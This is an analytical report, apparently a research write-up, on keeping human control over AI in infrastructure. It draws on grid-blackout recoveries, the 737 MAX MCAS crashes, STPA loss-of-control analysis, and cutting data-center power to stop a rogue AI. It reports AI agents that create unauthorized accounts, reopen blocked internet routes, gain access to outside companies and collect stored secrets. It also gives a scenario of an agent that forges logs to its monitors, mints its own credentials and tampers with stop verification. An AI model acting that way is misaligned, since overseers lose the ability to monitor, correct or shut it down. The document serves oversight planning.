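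The collapse took less than 90 seconds. Voltage in the Spanish grid began rising, and power plants automatically disconnected to avoid damage. Many of those plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a component of the electrical flow that affects voltage, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and triggered more disconnections. The three largest groups of disconnections removed 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, and total losses passed 2,500 megawatts before Spain and Portugal lost synchronization with the rest of the European grid. Automatic systems then cut off customers to save the grid, as planned, but these systems were designed mainly for shortages of generation and could not stop the cascade.

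Operators had no realistic chance to intervene. Spain has shunt reactors, which can lower the voltage, but operators had to decide to connect each one and then connect it manually. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, about 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The restart began within minutes. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) explains that Spain first drew on power from France and Morocco and then added its own black-start plants, which can start without outside power. Because Portugal borders only Spain, which was also dark, Portugal had to begin with two black-start plants of its own.

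The times in the table come from Power Magazine, Sizzltek's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Power Peak Digest, the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* and a statement by the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). They are given in Spanish local time.

| Time | Hours since collapse | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 0.2 | The first high-voltage line from France was live again |
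| 13:04 | 0.5 | The link from Morocco was live again |
| By 13:30 | 1 | Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun black starts |
| 13:35 | 1 | A second line from France was live, on the eastern coast |
| 15:30 | 3 | Eight separate areas in Spain were running from black-start plants |
| 18:36 | 6 | Portugal began to receive power from Spain |
| 22:00 | 9.5 | Spain had 62% of its substations and 43% of demand back |
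| 00:22 | 12 | Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored |
| 04:00 | 15.5 | Spain's transmission grid was fully restored |
| 07:00 | 18.5 | Spain had 99.95% of demand back |

A black start creates an island, a small section of grid that runs by itself. Portugal built its islands around the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant. INESC TEC reports that operators added customers in steps of about 5 megawatts at first, then 10, then 30. The steps have to be small because supply and demand must always match. If an island serves 50 megawatts, adding 5 increases demand by 10%, which the generators can probably follow. Adding 30 would increase demand by 60%, and the frequency might fall so far that the generators disconnected and the island lost power again. Once the island serves 300 megawatts, adding 30 increases demand by only 10%.

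Operators therefore had to choose where to restore power first. REN, the Portuguese grid operator, announced in *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) that it would start near the two plants and work outward, and that it was preparing to give priority to places such as hospitals, security forces and airports. Tapada do Outeiro restored power to parts of Greater Porto (REN, 2025).

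Many black-start attempts failed. In Spain, they failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighboring areas. Power Magazine lists several causes of delay across the two countries, including plants that had trouble starting and islands that became unstable because operators could not control the wind and solar power connected to them. Rooftop solar systems were a particular problem because operators could not monitor them. Portugal's two black starts eventually worked, but the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) reports failed starts and islands that operators had to rebuild.

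The national grid operators' own voice systems kept working throughout, but voice systems failed at regional distribution companies and power plants. Public phone networks were also failing across much of the peninsula, so the people coordinating the restart had difficulty reaching some of those carrying it out. The panel recommends that grid operators and key plants have at least 24 hours of voice and data communication that does not rely on public networks. Spain's full restoration took more than 15 hours, so a system with only a few hours of battery power would have failed partway through.

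The panel also wants realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and Digital Substation adds that operators should repeat them after significant changes to a plant's voltage controls or protection systems. The panel's recommendations are voluntary. Portugal had already announced its own measures, including €137 million of grid investment, more black-start plants, and solar panels and batteries for critical sites such as hospitals (Newsday, 2025).

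These events give some idea of the consequences of switching off a whole region's electricity to stop an AI. A planned shutdown would have some advantages over the 2025 blackout, because hospitals could prepare and black-start plants could have crews standing by. But in 2025 nobody was interfering with the restart, France and Morocco had power to spare, and the national operators could trust the readings on their screens. If an AI still had access to the control systems, staff might have to build islands without being able to trust those readings, and a false frequency reading could lead them to add customers too quickly and lose the island.

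### What each recovery depended on

| | Ukraine | Poland | Spain and Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local controls | Staff operated substations manually | Farms ran by themselves; plant staff reset controllers on site | Black-start plants held their own voltage and frequency |
| Trained staff | Experience of manual operation, but no plan for a hostile control system | Operators who could reload control programs | Staff at many companies who had to act in a coordinated order |
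| Spare equipment and backups | Replacements for communication devices | Working controllers, relays and communication devices; copies of control programs | Not among the main reported causes of delay |
| Communications | One company lost its internal phones | Farms lost contact with grid operators | National operators kept voice contact; many others lost it |
| Outside power | The high-voltage grid stayed live | The grid stayed live | France and Morocco helped Spain; Portugal waited six hours for Spain |

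Whether the surrounding grid still had power seems to explain most of the difference in how long customers were without electricity. Ukrainian crews only had to reconnect substations to a live grid. Spanish and Portuguese operators had to restore the grid itself, which took several times as long even though nobody had sabotaged their equipment. This is a strong reason for anyone trying to remove an AI from a grid to isolate one part at a time and keep the rest running.

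Spare equipment mattered more for returning to normal operation. The Ukrainian companies restored power without their communication devices but could not restore normal remote control without replacing them. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that utilities work out how many spares they need and arrange to borrow from one another. Borrowing would help less if the same attack, or the same AI, had disabled equipment at all of them.

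Communications matter more when a recovery involves more people. A crew that knows its own substation can do useful work with little guidance. Before joining two islands, staff on both sides must match their voltage and frequency, and an error can black out both. The Polish farms needed no communication to keep generating, although the grid operators could not have stopped them remotely.

### Would it work on a more automated grid?

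ICS-CERT credits the quick Ukrainian recovery to the companies' experience with manual operation, and warns that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because all three companies had this experience and all three recovered, so there is no company without it to compare them with. The companies had also automated their substations enough for someone to open breakers remotely, which SANS and E-ISAC think is part of why they were attractive targets. They could still work the equipment by hand, and a utility elsewhere could combine automation with manual operation in the same way if it was willing to pay for the practice.

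The number of sites is a bigger obstacle. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including the drive, 20 crews could close the breakers at 50 substations in two and a half hours, but 500 substations would take them 25 hours. Continuing to operate by hand takes even more people. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would require more than 200 people working 40-hour weeks. The Ukrainian companies may not have needed that many, since distribution breakers can stay closed for long periods, but a utility that had cut its field staff could run short of people well before 75 days had passed.

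Some tasks also have to be done faster than people can do them. In April 2025, Spanish operators had the equipment to lower the voltage but could not use it in time. The expert panel therefore recommends automatic control of the shunt reactors. This should help prevent another such blackout, but it adds one more function that people cannot take over by hand if they stop trusting the automation.

Poland may be a better model than Ukraine for a highly automated grid. Its wind and solar farms lost their outside connection and kept running on simple local controls, with nobody on site. A utility that designs its equipment this way can cut off an AI at the control center and let each site run on its own for a while. But during the Iberian restart, wind and solar plants running without supervision made the islands harder to stabilize. Local controls would have to work on a weak grid as well as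 a strong one. They would also have to be free of the AI that the utility was trying to remove, which is less certain now that manufacturers are building AI into such devices.

So the Ukrainian result applies only in part. Closing breakers by hand should work wherever the wider grid is still live, there are enough crews to cover the sites, and the crews have practiced. In none of the three cases did a utility have to restart a dead grid while its own control system worked against it. CISA told infrastructure operators in 2016 to plan on the assumption that a compromised control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process." Its advice was about human intruders, but a plan based on that assumption would need few changes to cover an AI.

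SANS and E-ISAC describe some steps such a plan could include. Staff would first stop accepting commands from any computer they no longer trusted and shut down network connections the grid didn't need. They would run the equipment manually while they investigated, then rebuild the control computers from stored copies of the software and settings. SANS and E-ISAC call this last step a "cyber blackstart." As with an electrical blackstart, a utility has to prepare its starting point in advance.

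### How much damage a grid attack could do

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a blackout would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

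The Ukrainian figures allow a rough check of GovAI's estimate. If each of the 225,000 customers was one person and the outage lasted three hours, it totaled 675,000 person-hours. The blackout GovAI describes would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 25,000 times as many. Since one customer is often a whole household, the true ratio is probably closer to 10,000, in line with what GovAI estimates. Even if 50 million people had all lost power for 16 hours in the Iberian blackout, which overstates the event, the total would have been 800 million person-hours, about 5% of what GovAI describes.

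GovAI's figures imply a cost of about $140 per person per day. At that rate, the Ukrainian outage would have cost a few million dollars and the Iberian blackout less than $5 billion. The rate is probably too high for short outages, since food spoils and water systems fail only after some time. An AI that did what the attackers did in Ukraine would cause far less than $1.4 billion in damage, the lower limit for a serious event on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed for loss of control.

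GovAI found no single technical obstacle to an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. The main difficulty is organizational, because attackers would need to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The strongest states may already be able to do this, but they have good reason to fear retaliation. GovAI considers $10 billion attacks much easier, and suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful warning level for AI developers. At the same rate per person, $10 billion in damage would be about twice the Iberian blackout.

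This estimate concerns people who use AI to attack a grid from outside. It applies less to an AI that utilities have installed themselves, as in the published scenario where American utilities hand much of the grid to AI systems. Such an AI would already have access to many sites, so the organizational difficulty that GovAI identifies would be smaller. Grid operators in 2026 mostly use AI for forecasts and advice, so this situation has not yet arisen.

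People's misuse of AI is a present concern. CERT Polska believes that a language model probably wrote part of the program that destroyed files at the Polish manufacturing company. People launched that program, so this was misuse of AI rather than loss of control over an AI system.

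## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that kept overriding its pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On one of them, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the pilots had a manual fallback, a wheel in the cockpit, but could not turn it, whereas crews at the Ukrainian substations could close breakers by hand. The function was conventional automation that did not learn and had no aims, so the case is only an analogy for an AI that resists removal. It is useful because flight recorders logged, second by second, what the automation did and what the pilots did to counter it.

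### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Its angle, called the trim, determines whether the aircraft tends to climb or dive when the pilot applies no force to the control column. On the 737, pilots normally adjust the trim with switches that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a hand wheel. The column moves the elevators, which are smaller surfaces at the back of the stabilizer. If the trim is far enough off, the elevators cannot counteract it.

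The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. In some unusual maneuvers, such as those close to a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by automatically moving the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. It operated only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up.

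MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS trimmed the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it trimmed the nose down again, however brief the correction had been. Each command also moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of its position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the elevators to counter.

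The pilots' trim was also slower than MCAS. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 units (a unit is about one degree) in nine seconds, while nine seconds of the captain's trim moved it back only 1.9 units. At that rate, a pilot needed about 12 seconds to undo a full activation. A pilot who trimmed for only two seconds recovered less than half a unit, and MCAS could move the stabilizer another 2.5 units after the five-second pause.

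### The two Lion Air flights

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. One of its angle-of-attack sensors was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and nobody had noticed.

KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) found that the same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. That crew turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches, trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely. But their entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault. The next crew took off with the same bad sensor and with MCAS able to act again.

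On flight 610, the stick shaker was vibrating the control column to warn of a stall, and the crew's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain countered the nose-down commands with nose-up trim more than 20 times in about six minutes. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches.

The pilots could hardly have diagnosed the problem, because Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. According to investigators' findings reported by Euronews (2019), nobody had told them how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the final report lists nine contributing factors, so the design alone did not cause the crash.

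On November 7, nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised checklist for a runaway stabilizer. It required them to turn off the electric trim, leave it off for the rest of the flight and trim by hand. A note allowed them to use the electric trim first to relieve the force on the column, but did not require this. The next crew to need the checklist relieved only part of the force.

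### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On March 10, 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on flight 302 failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. It soon showed 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor never showed more than 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started, and the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display fell below the true values. The table shows what happened after MCAS first activated. It draws on the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) and, for the lowest stabilizer position, its *Interim report* (2020). The stabilizer was at 4.6 units when the sequence began, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

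| Minutes and seconds since MCAS first acted | Event | Stabilizer afterward (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS trims nose down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 0:14 | The captain trims up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS trims down again until the captain interrupts it | 0.4 |
| 0:28 | The captain trims up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:38 | The crew turns off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 0:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but nothing moves | 2.3 |
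| 1:49 | The first officer tries the hand wheel, which does not turn | 2.3 |
| 3:11 | The electric trim is back on, and the crew trims up twice, very briefly | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS trims down for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3:44 | The recording ends | |

The crew found the right cut-out switches in 38 seconds. The switches stopped MCAS by disabling the trim motor, but the pilots' own electric trim needed the same motor, so they lost that too. The stabilizer stayed where MCAS and the captain's partial corrections had left it. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the nose up.

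The pilots also received contradictory warnings. The stick shaker, which warns of a stall, ran almost to the end of the flight. One minute and 21 seconds after the first activation, another alarm began, correctly warning that the aircraft was flying too fast. All 157 people on board died, less than six minutes after the takeoff roll began.

### Why the hand wheel would not turn

The hand wheel moves the stabilizer mechanically, against the force of the air on the tail. The interim report found that the wheel takes more force to turn as the mis-trim increases. Mis-trim is how far the stabilizer is from the position that would keep the aircraft level with no force on the column. As it increases, the pilots also have to pull harder on the column.

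In July 2019 the investigators tested the manual trim wheel in a training simulator in Addis Ababa. With the stabilizer at 2.5 units, close to its position on the flight, pilots could barely move the wheel at 220 knots and could not move it at all at 250 or 300. Even if they could have turned it, trimming would have been slow, because each unit of trim takes about 15 turns and correcting the mis-trim at 300 knots would have taken 42 turns.

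That December, a team that included Boeing and the FAA measured the forces on a test rig in Seattle.

| Condition | Force on the wheel | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 pounds | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 pounds | Possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 pounds | Jerky and tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 pounds | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |
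| 340 knots, 2.5 units out of trim, as on flight 302 | Unknown | Beyond the rig's limit |

Nobody has therefore used this rig to measure the force the first officer faced. It was probably higher than the last row implies, since the working airspeed sensor showed 360 to 375 knots for much of this phase. The first officer gave up after about five seconds, and the captain could not easily have helped because he also had to apply force to the control column. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight had managed with the same kind of wheel, so whether this fallback works depends on the aircraft's speed and trim when the crew tries it.

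### How much was the crew's doing?

The French accident investigation agency, BEA, assisted with the Ethiopian investigation. Its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* agrees that MCAS contributed to the crash but objects that the Ethiopian report names it as the only probable cause. The crew left the engines at takeoff thrust, which made the aircraft too fast and the trim wheel harder to turn. They also used the electric trim too little and skipped the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which would have had them turn off the automatic throttle and reduce thrust before MCAS activated. Pilots who flew the sequence in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to keep trimming until the force on the column eased.

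These criticisms seem fair about what would have saved the flight, but they are less convincing as a defense of the design, because a system whose safety depends on two pilots sorting out contradictory alarms within seconds will sometimes fail. The BEA itself attributes part of the problem to training. After the Lion Air crash, the airline had distributed information about MCAS through an app that could not show whether pilots had understood it. The FAA later required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly a crew carried out a procedure.

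### Accidents as failures of a control loop

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards without assuming that a part must break. Engineers have used it in safety-critical industries for years. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as failures of a control loop, like the one that keeps a water tank at a set level. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each process and what feedback returns. Next they look for commands that would be unsafe, and finally they ask how each could arise.

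The third step uses four kinds of unsafe control action. The events of flight 302 supply an example of each.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from flight 302 |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | Nobody reduced thrust when the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed |
| A command creates a hazard | MCAS trimmed the nose down although only the failed sensor showed a high angle |
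| A command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The crew turned off the electric trim before bringing the stabilizer back |
| A command lasts too long or not long enough | The captain trimmed up for 2 seconds when undoing the first activation needed about 12 |

Three of the four examples are the pilots' actions, but analysts do not use the STPA table to assign blame. In the fourth step, they look for why each action made sense to whoever took it. The BEA concludes, for example, that the crew probably never saw the messages warning that their airspeed readings disagreed, which may explain why they did not start the checklist that covers thrust.

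The first officer gave the right command with the hand wheel, but the equipment did not carry it out, so this failure does not fit any of the four kinds of unsafe command. STPA covers it in the fourth step, where analysts also consider correct commands that have no effect. An analyst who stopped at the list of unsafe commands would miss the most important finding for anyone planning a fallback.

The method also draws attention to how the parts interacted. The sensor was the only part that had to fail for the crash to happen. MCAS followed its programming, and the switches worked as the manual described. The danger came from the pilots and MCAS both controlling the same stabilizer, with each correction by one prompting the next command from the other.

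### Applying the method to AI

Barrett and colleagues, a group convened by the British organization Arcadia Impact, use STPA to organize the ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. In their model, the controller is human and the AI is part of the process being controlled. For each component of the control loop, they list characteristics of AI that could make that component fail. They present these in a table of prompts for people who run such systems.

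Several prompts apply directly to removing an AI from infrastructure. Operators may be unwilling to shut an AI down because of the dependence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. They may also react too slowly, or be wrong about what the AI can do or what it is pursuing. The AI may carry out commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals. It may also manipulate the check that confirms who is giving an order, so that it can treat its real operator as an imposter. The verified stop requests that worked well in the ShutdownMod tests therefore help only if the agent cannot tamper with the verification.

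Of the four kinds of unsafe control action, those involving timing and duration are likely to be especially difficult with AI, according to the paper, because AI and people can act at such different speeds. Flight 302 is some evidence for this, since conventional automation was fast enough to overwhelm the crew even with a five-second delay.

The paper presents a framework but offers little evidence so far that it works. Its one worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their approach with other methods, and they leave open whether it would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

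The paper also examines only a simple loop, leaving out groups of AI agents and cases in which an AI is itself the controller. This is a serious gap for infrastructure. A utility could treat an agent that adjusts set points as part of the process its staff control, but that would hide the kind of conflict that brought down flight 302, in which a person and a machine give opposing commands to the same equipment. The paper leaves such cases to future work.

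### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS in three main ways.

MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and ignores a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees. On flight 302 the difference reached 59 degrees, so the redesigned MCAS would not have activated.

MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. The pilots' trim switches no longer reset it, and it cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value.

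Finally, MCAS has limited authority. It stops moving the stabilizer while the elevators can still move enough to control the aircraft. Boeing promises in its *737 Updates* that MCAS will "never provide more input than the pilot can counteract" with the column alone.

The aircraft's two flight control computers now also check each other and shut down erroneous stabilizer commands. Boeing revised or added eight procedures and proposed new training. The hand wheel is not on the FAA's list of changes. After Boeing analyzed and tested the forces needed to turn it, the FAA accepted that they met the requirements up to the maximum operating speed of 340 knots. That finding is compatible with what happened on flight 302, which was flying faster than 340 knots and was badly out of trim. The redesign makes crews much less likely to need the wheel in those conditions, but it does not make the wheel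 easier to turn.

Of the three changes, limited authority is probably the most useful model for AI in infrastructure, because it works even if nobody notices a problem or reaches a switch. A water utility could set a tank's controller to reject any set point above 4.5 meters, from any source. The tank would then not overflow on an AI agent's orders unless the agent could change the limit. Comparing two sensors would help less, because it protects against bad data but not against an AI that pursues the wrong goal with accurate data.

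### What carries over to AI

Flight 302 shows that an off switch can work as designed and still leave operators unable to recover. The cut-out stopped the automation from moving the stabilizer but did not reverse the movements it had already made, and the manual fallback was too weak to reverse them. The 2018 instructions left crews to judge whether to correct the stabilizer with the powered controls before using the cut-out, and that order mattered more than how quickly they acted. A utility might face the same choice with an agent that had driven equipment far from its normal state. If staff disconnect the agent at once, they may also lose the powered controls they need to bring the equipment back. If they use those controls first, the agent has longer to interfere. A separate switch that disconnected only the agent would avoid this choice.

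The wheel also shows why test conditions matter for a fallback. Turning it on the ground took 9 pounds of force, so a crew that practiced there would have had good reason to trust it. Staff at a water or power company would learn more by trying manual operation with the equipment in the worst state the automation could leave it in, as far as is safe.

Flight 302 in some respects comes close to loss of control as MITRE defines it for industrial equipment, since the pilots still could not move the stabilizer after the interference had stopped. It does not meet the definitions written for AI, because MCAS was a fixed rule. Five seconds after the cut-out, MCAS repeated its command, but the stabilizer did not move. MCAS had no other way to reach it and could not search for one. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found a new route to the internet after staff had closed the old one. The crashes therefore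 provide no evidence about how an adaptive system would respond to a cut-out switch, or whether the switch would stop it.

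## Cutting power to a data center to stop an AI

Cutting the electricity to a data center is often suggested as a last resort because it would stop the AI program itself, whereas the cut-out switches on the 737 MAX disconnected MCAS from the tail but left its computer running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut the power both lawfully and swiftly, and that a data center cut off from the grid might keep its computers running anyway. No authority is publicly known to have tried this against an AI, so the evidence comes from the paper's scenario, the law, and days when data centers left the grid for ordinary electrical reasons.

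### Six steps, ending at the grid

Colgan and colleagues put a power cut last in a series of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer and the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and removal of credentials | The developer and the cloud provider | The AI holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
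| 3. Shutdown of the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges and the data center operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
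| 6. Disconnection from the grid | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The people who act in the early steps know the AI and can stop it without stopping much else. A utility sees only a building that uses a lot of electricity. If the building does lose power, every other customer's computers there shut down too.

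Tests provide some evidence that the first two steps can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created accounts that the company did not know about. Rep. Lieu's office, which is campaigning for a legal kill switch, cites a second case. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. The models had internet access because a vendor had left a path open. Anthropic apparently learned of this only through the review.

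Authorities would need the last step only if the earlier ones had failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four ways that could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to act because the AI is operating autonomously. The AI may have turned the system's own credentials and monitoring against the people who rely on them. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures are not independent, because a capable AI could bring about any of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

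### An agent in leased data center space

In the paper's example, a developer licenses an advanced model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, where many companies rent space for computers. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It starts extracting payments, which it presents as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders can respond.

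Monitoring, the first step, fails because the agent gives the firm false logs that show nothing wrong. Revoking the agent's credentials, the second step, fails because the agent has used the firm's verified billing relationship to create more for itself, and nobody has a complete list. The third step fails because the license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the modified agent or the hardware it runs on.

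That leaves the data center operator, the network companies and the utility. The operator seems by far the most useful because it controls the building's breakers, generators and outgoing cables. It could switch off one customer's machines and leave the others running. Without the operator's help, the network companies could isolate the agent but not stop it, and the utility could cut grid power but not the generators. Colgan and colleagues reach a similar view. They see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown if private firms do not act voluntarily, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop."

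The paper uses RAND's definition of loss of control, which the example probably meets because the agent has entered so many utilities and hospitals. But the agent does not operate any of their equipment, so no utility has lost control in the sense engineers use.

Colgan and colleagues also separate loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure, arguing that the latter two have owners whom authorities can order to act. This distinction looks weak in their own example, because the firm and the data center operator are both known and a court could give orders to either.

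### Finding the computers

The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the AI, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and the institutions that would have to apply it.

The agent in the example is easy to locate because it runs in leased space. Locating an AI is generally harder, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. A government that kept a list of the largest training centers would miss most of the sites that could run the system.

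*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, 2025) notes that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. Even a complete map of that hardware would not show which buildings were running a particular agent at a given time. The strongest systems also run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An order to cut power to one building might only reduce the number of copies of the agent running.

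### What happens when a data center loses the grid

Data centers have backup power to keep the computers running through grid faults. *Incident Review*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's power grid, explains how it works. When the voltage drops, batteries or a flywheel take over instantly and run until a generator starts and can carry the load. In some designs the computers return to grid power automatically once the voltage is normal, and in others someone has to switch them back.

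Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running without the grid. Two events in Northern Virginia fit that description.

On July 10, 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed. The line's automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect it, which caused six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centers have controls that count such disturbances and typically move the building to backup power after three within a minute. The first three faults came within 16 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data center demand left the grid, and about 1,260 of them did not return for hours.

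The event of July 22, 2026 was more than twice as large. PJM, the region's grid operator, reports that a mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m. and that data centers using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The switch raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, which is less than the sum of the two waves but matches the drop in overall demand from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, or nearly 4%. Henry's *Large Load Risk*, a note from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, puts the total at roughly 3,000 megawatts. PJM does not report how long the data centers stayed on backup power. It also lists an event of about 1,500 megawatts on February 17, 2025.

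These events are good evidence that backup power works at scale, but they differ from a deliberate shutdown. In 2024 the data centers' own controls disconnected them from the grid, not the utility's equipment, and in 2026 data centers again disconnected without being told to. The grid was available again almost at once, so the events do not show how long the data centers could have run without it. After the first few hours, that would depend mostly on fuel, which trucks can deliver. An order that applied only to the utility would not stop the generators or the fuel deliveries.

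A few hours can matter a great deal, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents kept collecting stored secrets until staff stopped the first runs.

Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, in July 2026, the Department of Energy told data centers on the East Coast to switch from the grid to their backup generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning. The measure relied on the generators to keep the computers running, so anyone trying to stop an AI by cutting grid power would also need the authority to shut off the generators.

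The effect on the grid is probably a smaller obstacle. A sudden loss of demand raises voltage and frequency, which can damage equipment, but PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits nine minutes after losing 3,800 megawatts of demand. A single data center usually draws much less than that. Cutting power to a whole cluster of data centers would need some coordination with the grid operator. Reconnecting them would too, since NERC warns that the uncontrolled return of large loads could also cause problems.

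Regulators are now writing rules to keep data centers connected to the grid. On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to propose a first set of binding standards for data centers by the end of the year. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each sent the commission proposals in November. Grid operators also want data centers to stay connected through brief faults, and standards on that should follow in 2027. These rules aren't meant to give officials a way to switch a data center off, but regulators could use this opportunity to create one. NERC already advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. A similar agreement could require a customer to shut down its generators in an emergency.

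### Who could give the order

Colgan and colleagues argue that existing law was written for different emergencies. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal. Electricity rules do not cover cases where an industrial facility must be disconnected urgently, or where a program in one building harms people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but the AI might use the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

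The paper's conclusion is narrower than its headline claim may suggest. It focuses on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify, and sets aside a civilizational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In such an emergency, officials would probably act first and argue about their authority afterward, but they would still have to find the computers and deal with the generators.

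Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals would not close the gap because they address who should decide to stop a system, not how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would require large developers to have a shutdown ability, but this covers only the third step in the table. In the paper's example, the developer has no control over the modified agent, so the bill would help only if it also required developers to keep a way to stop the models they license to others.

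In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

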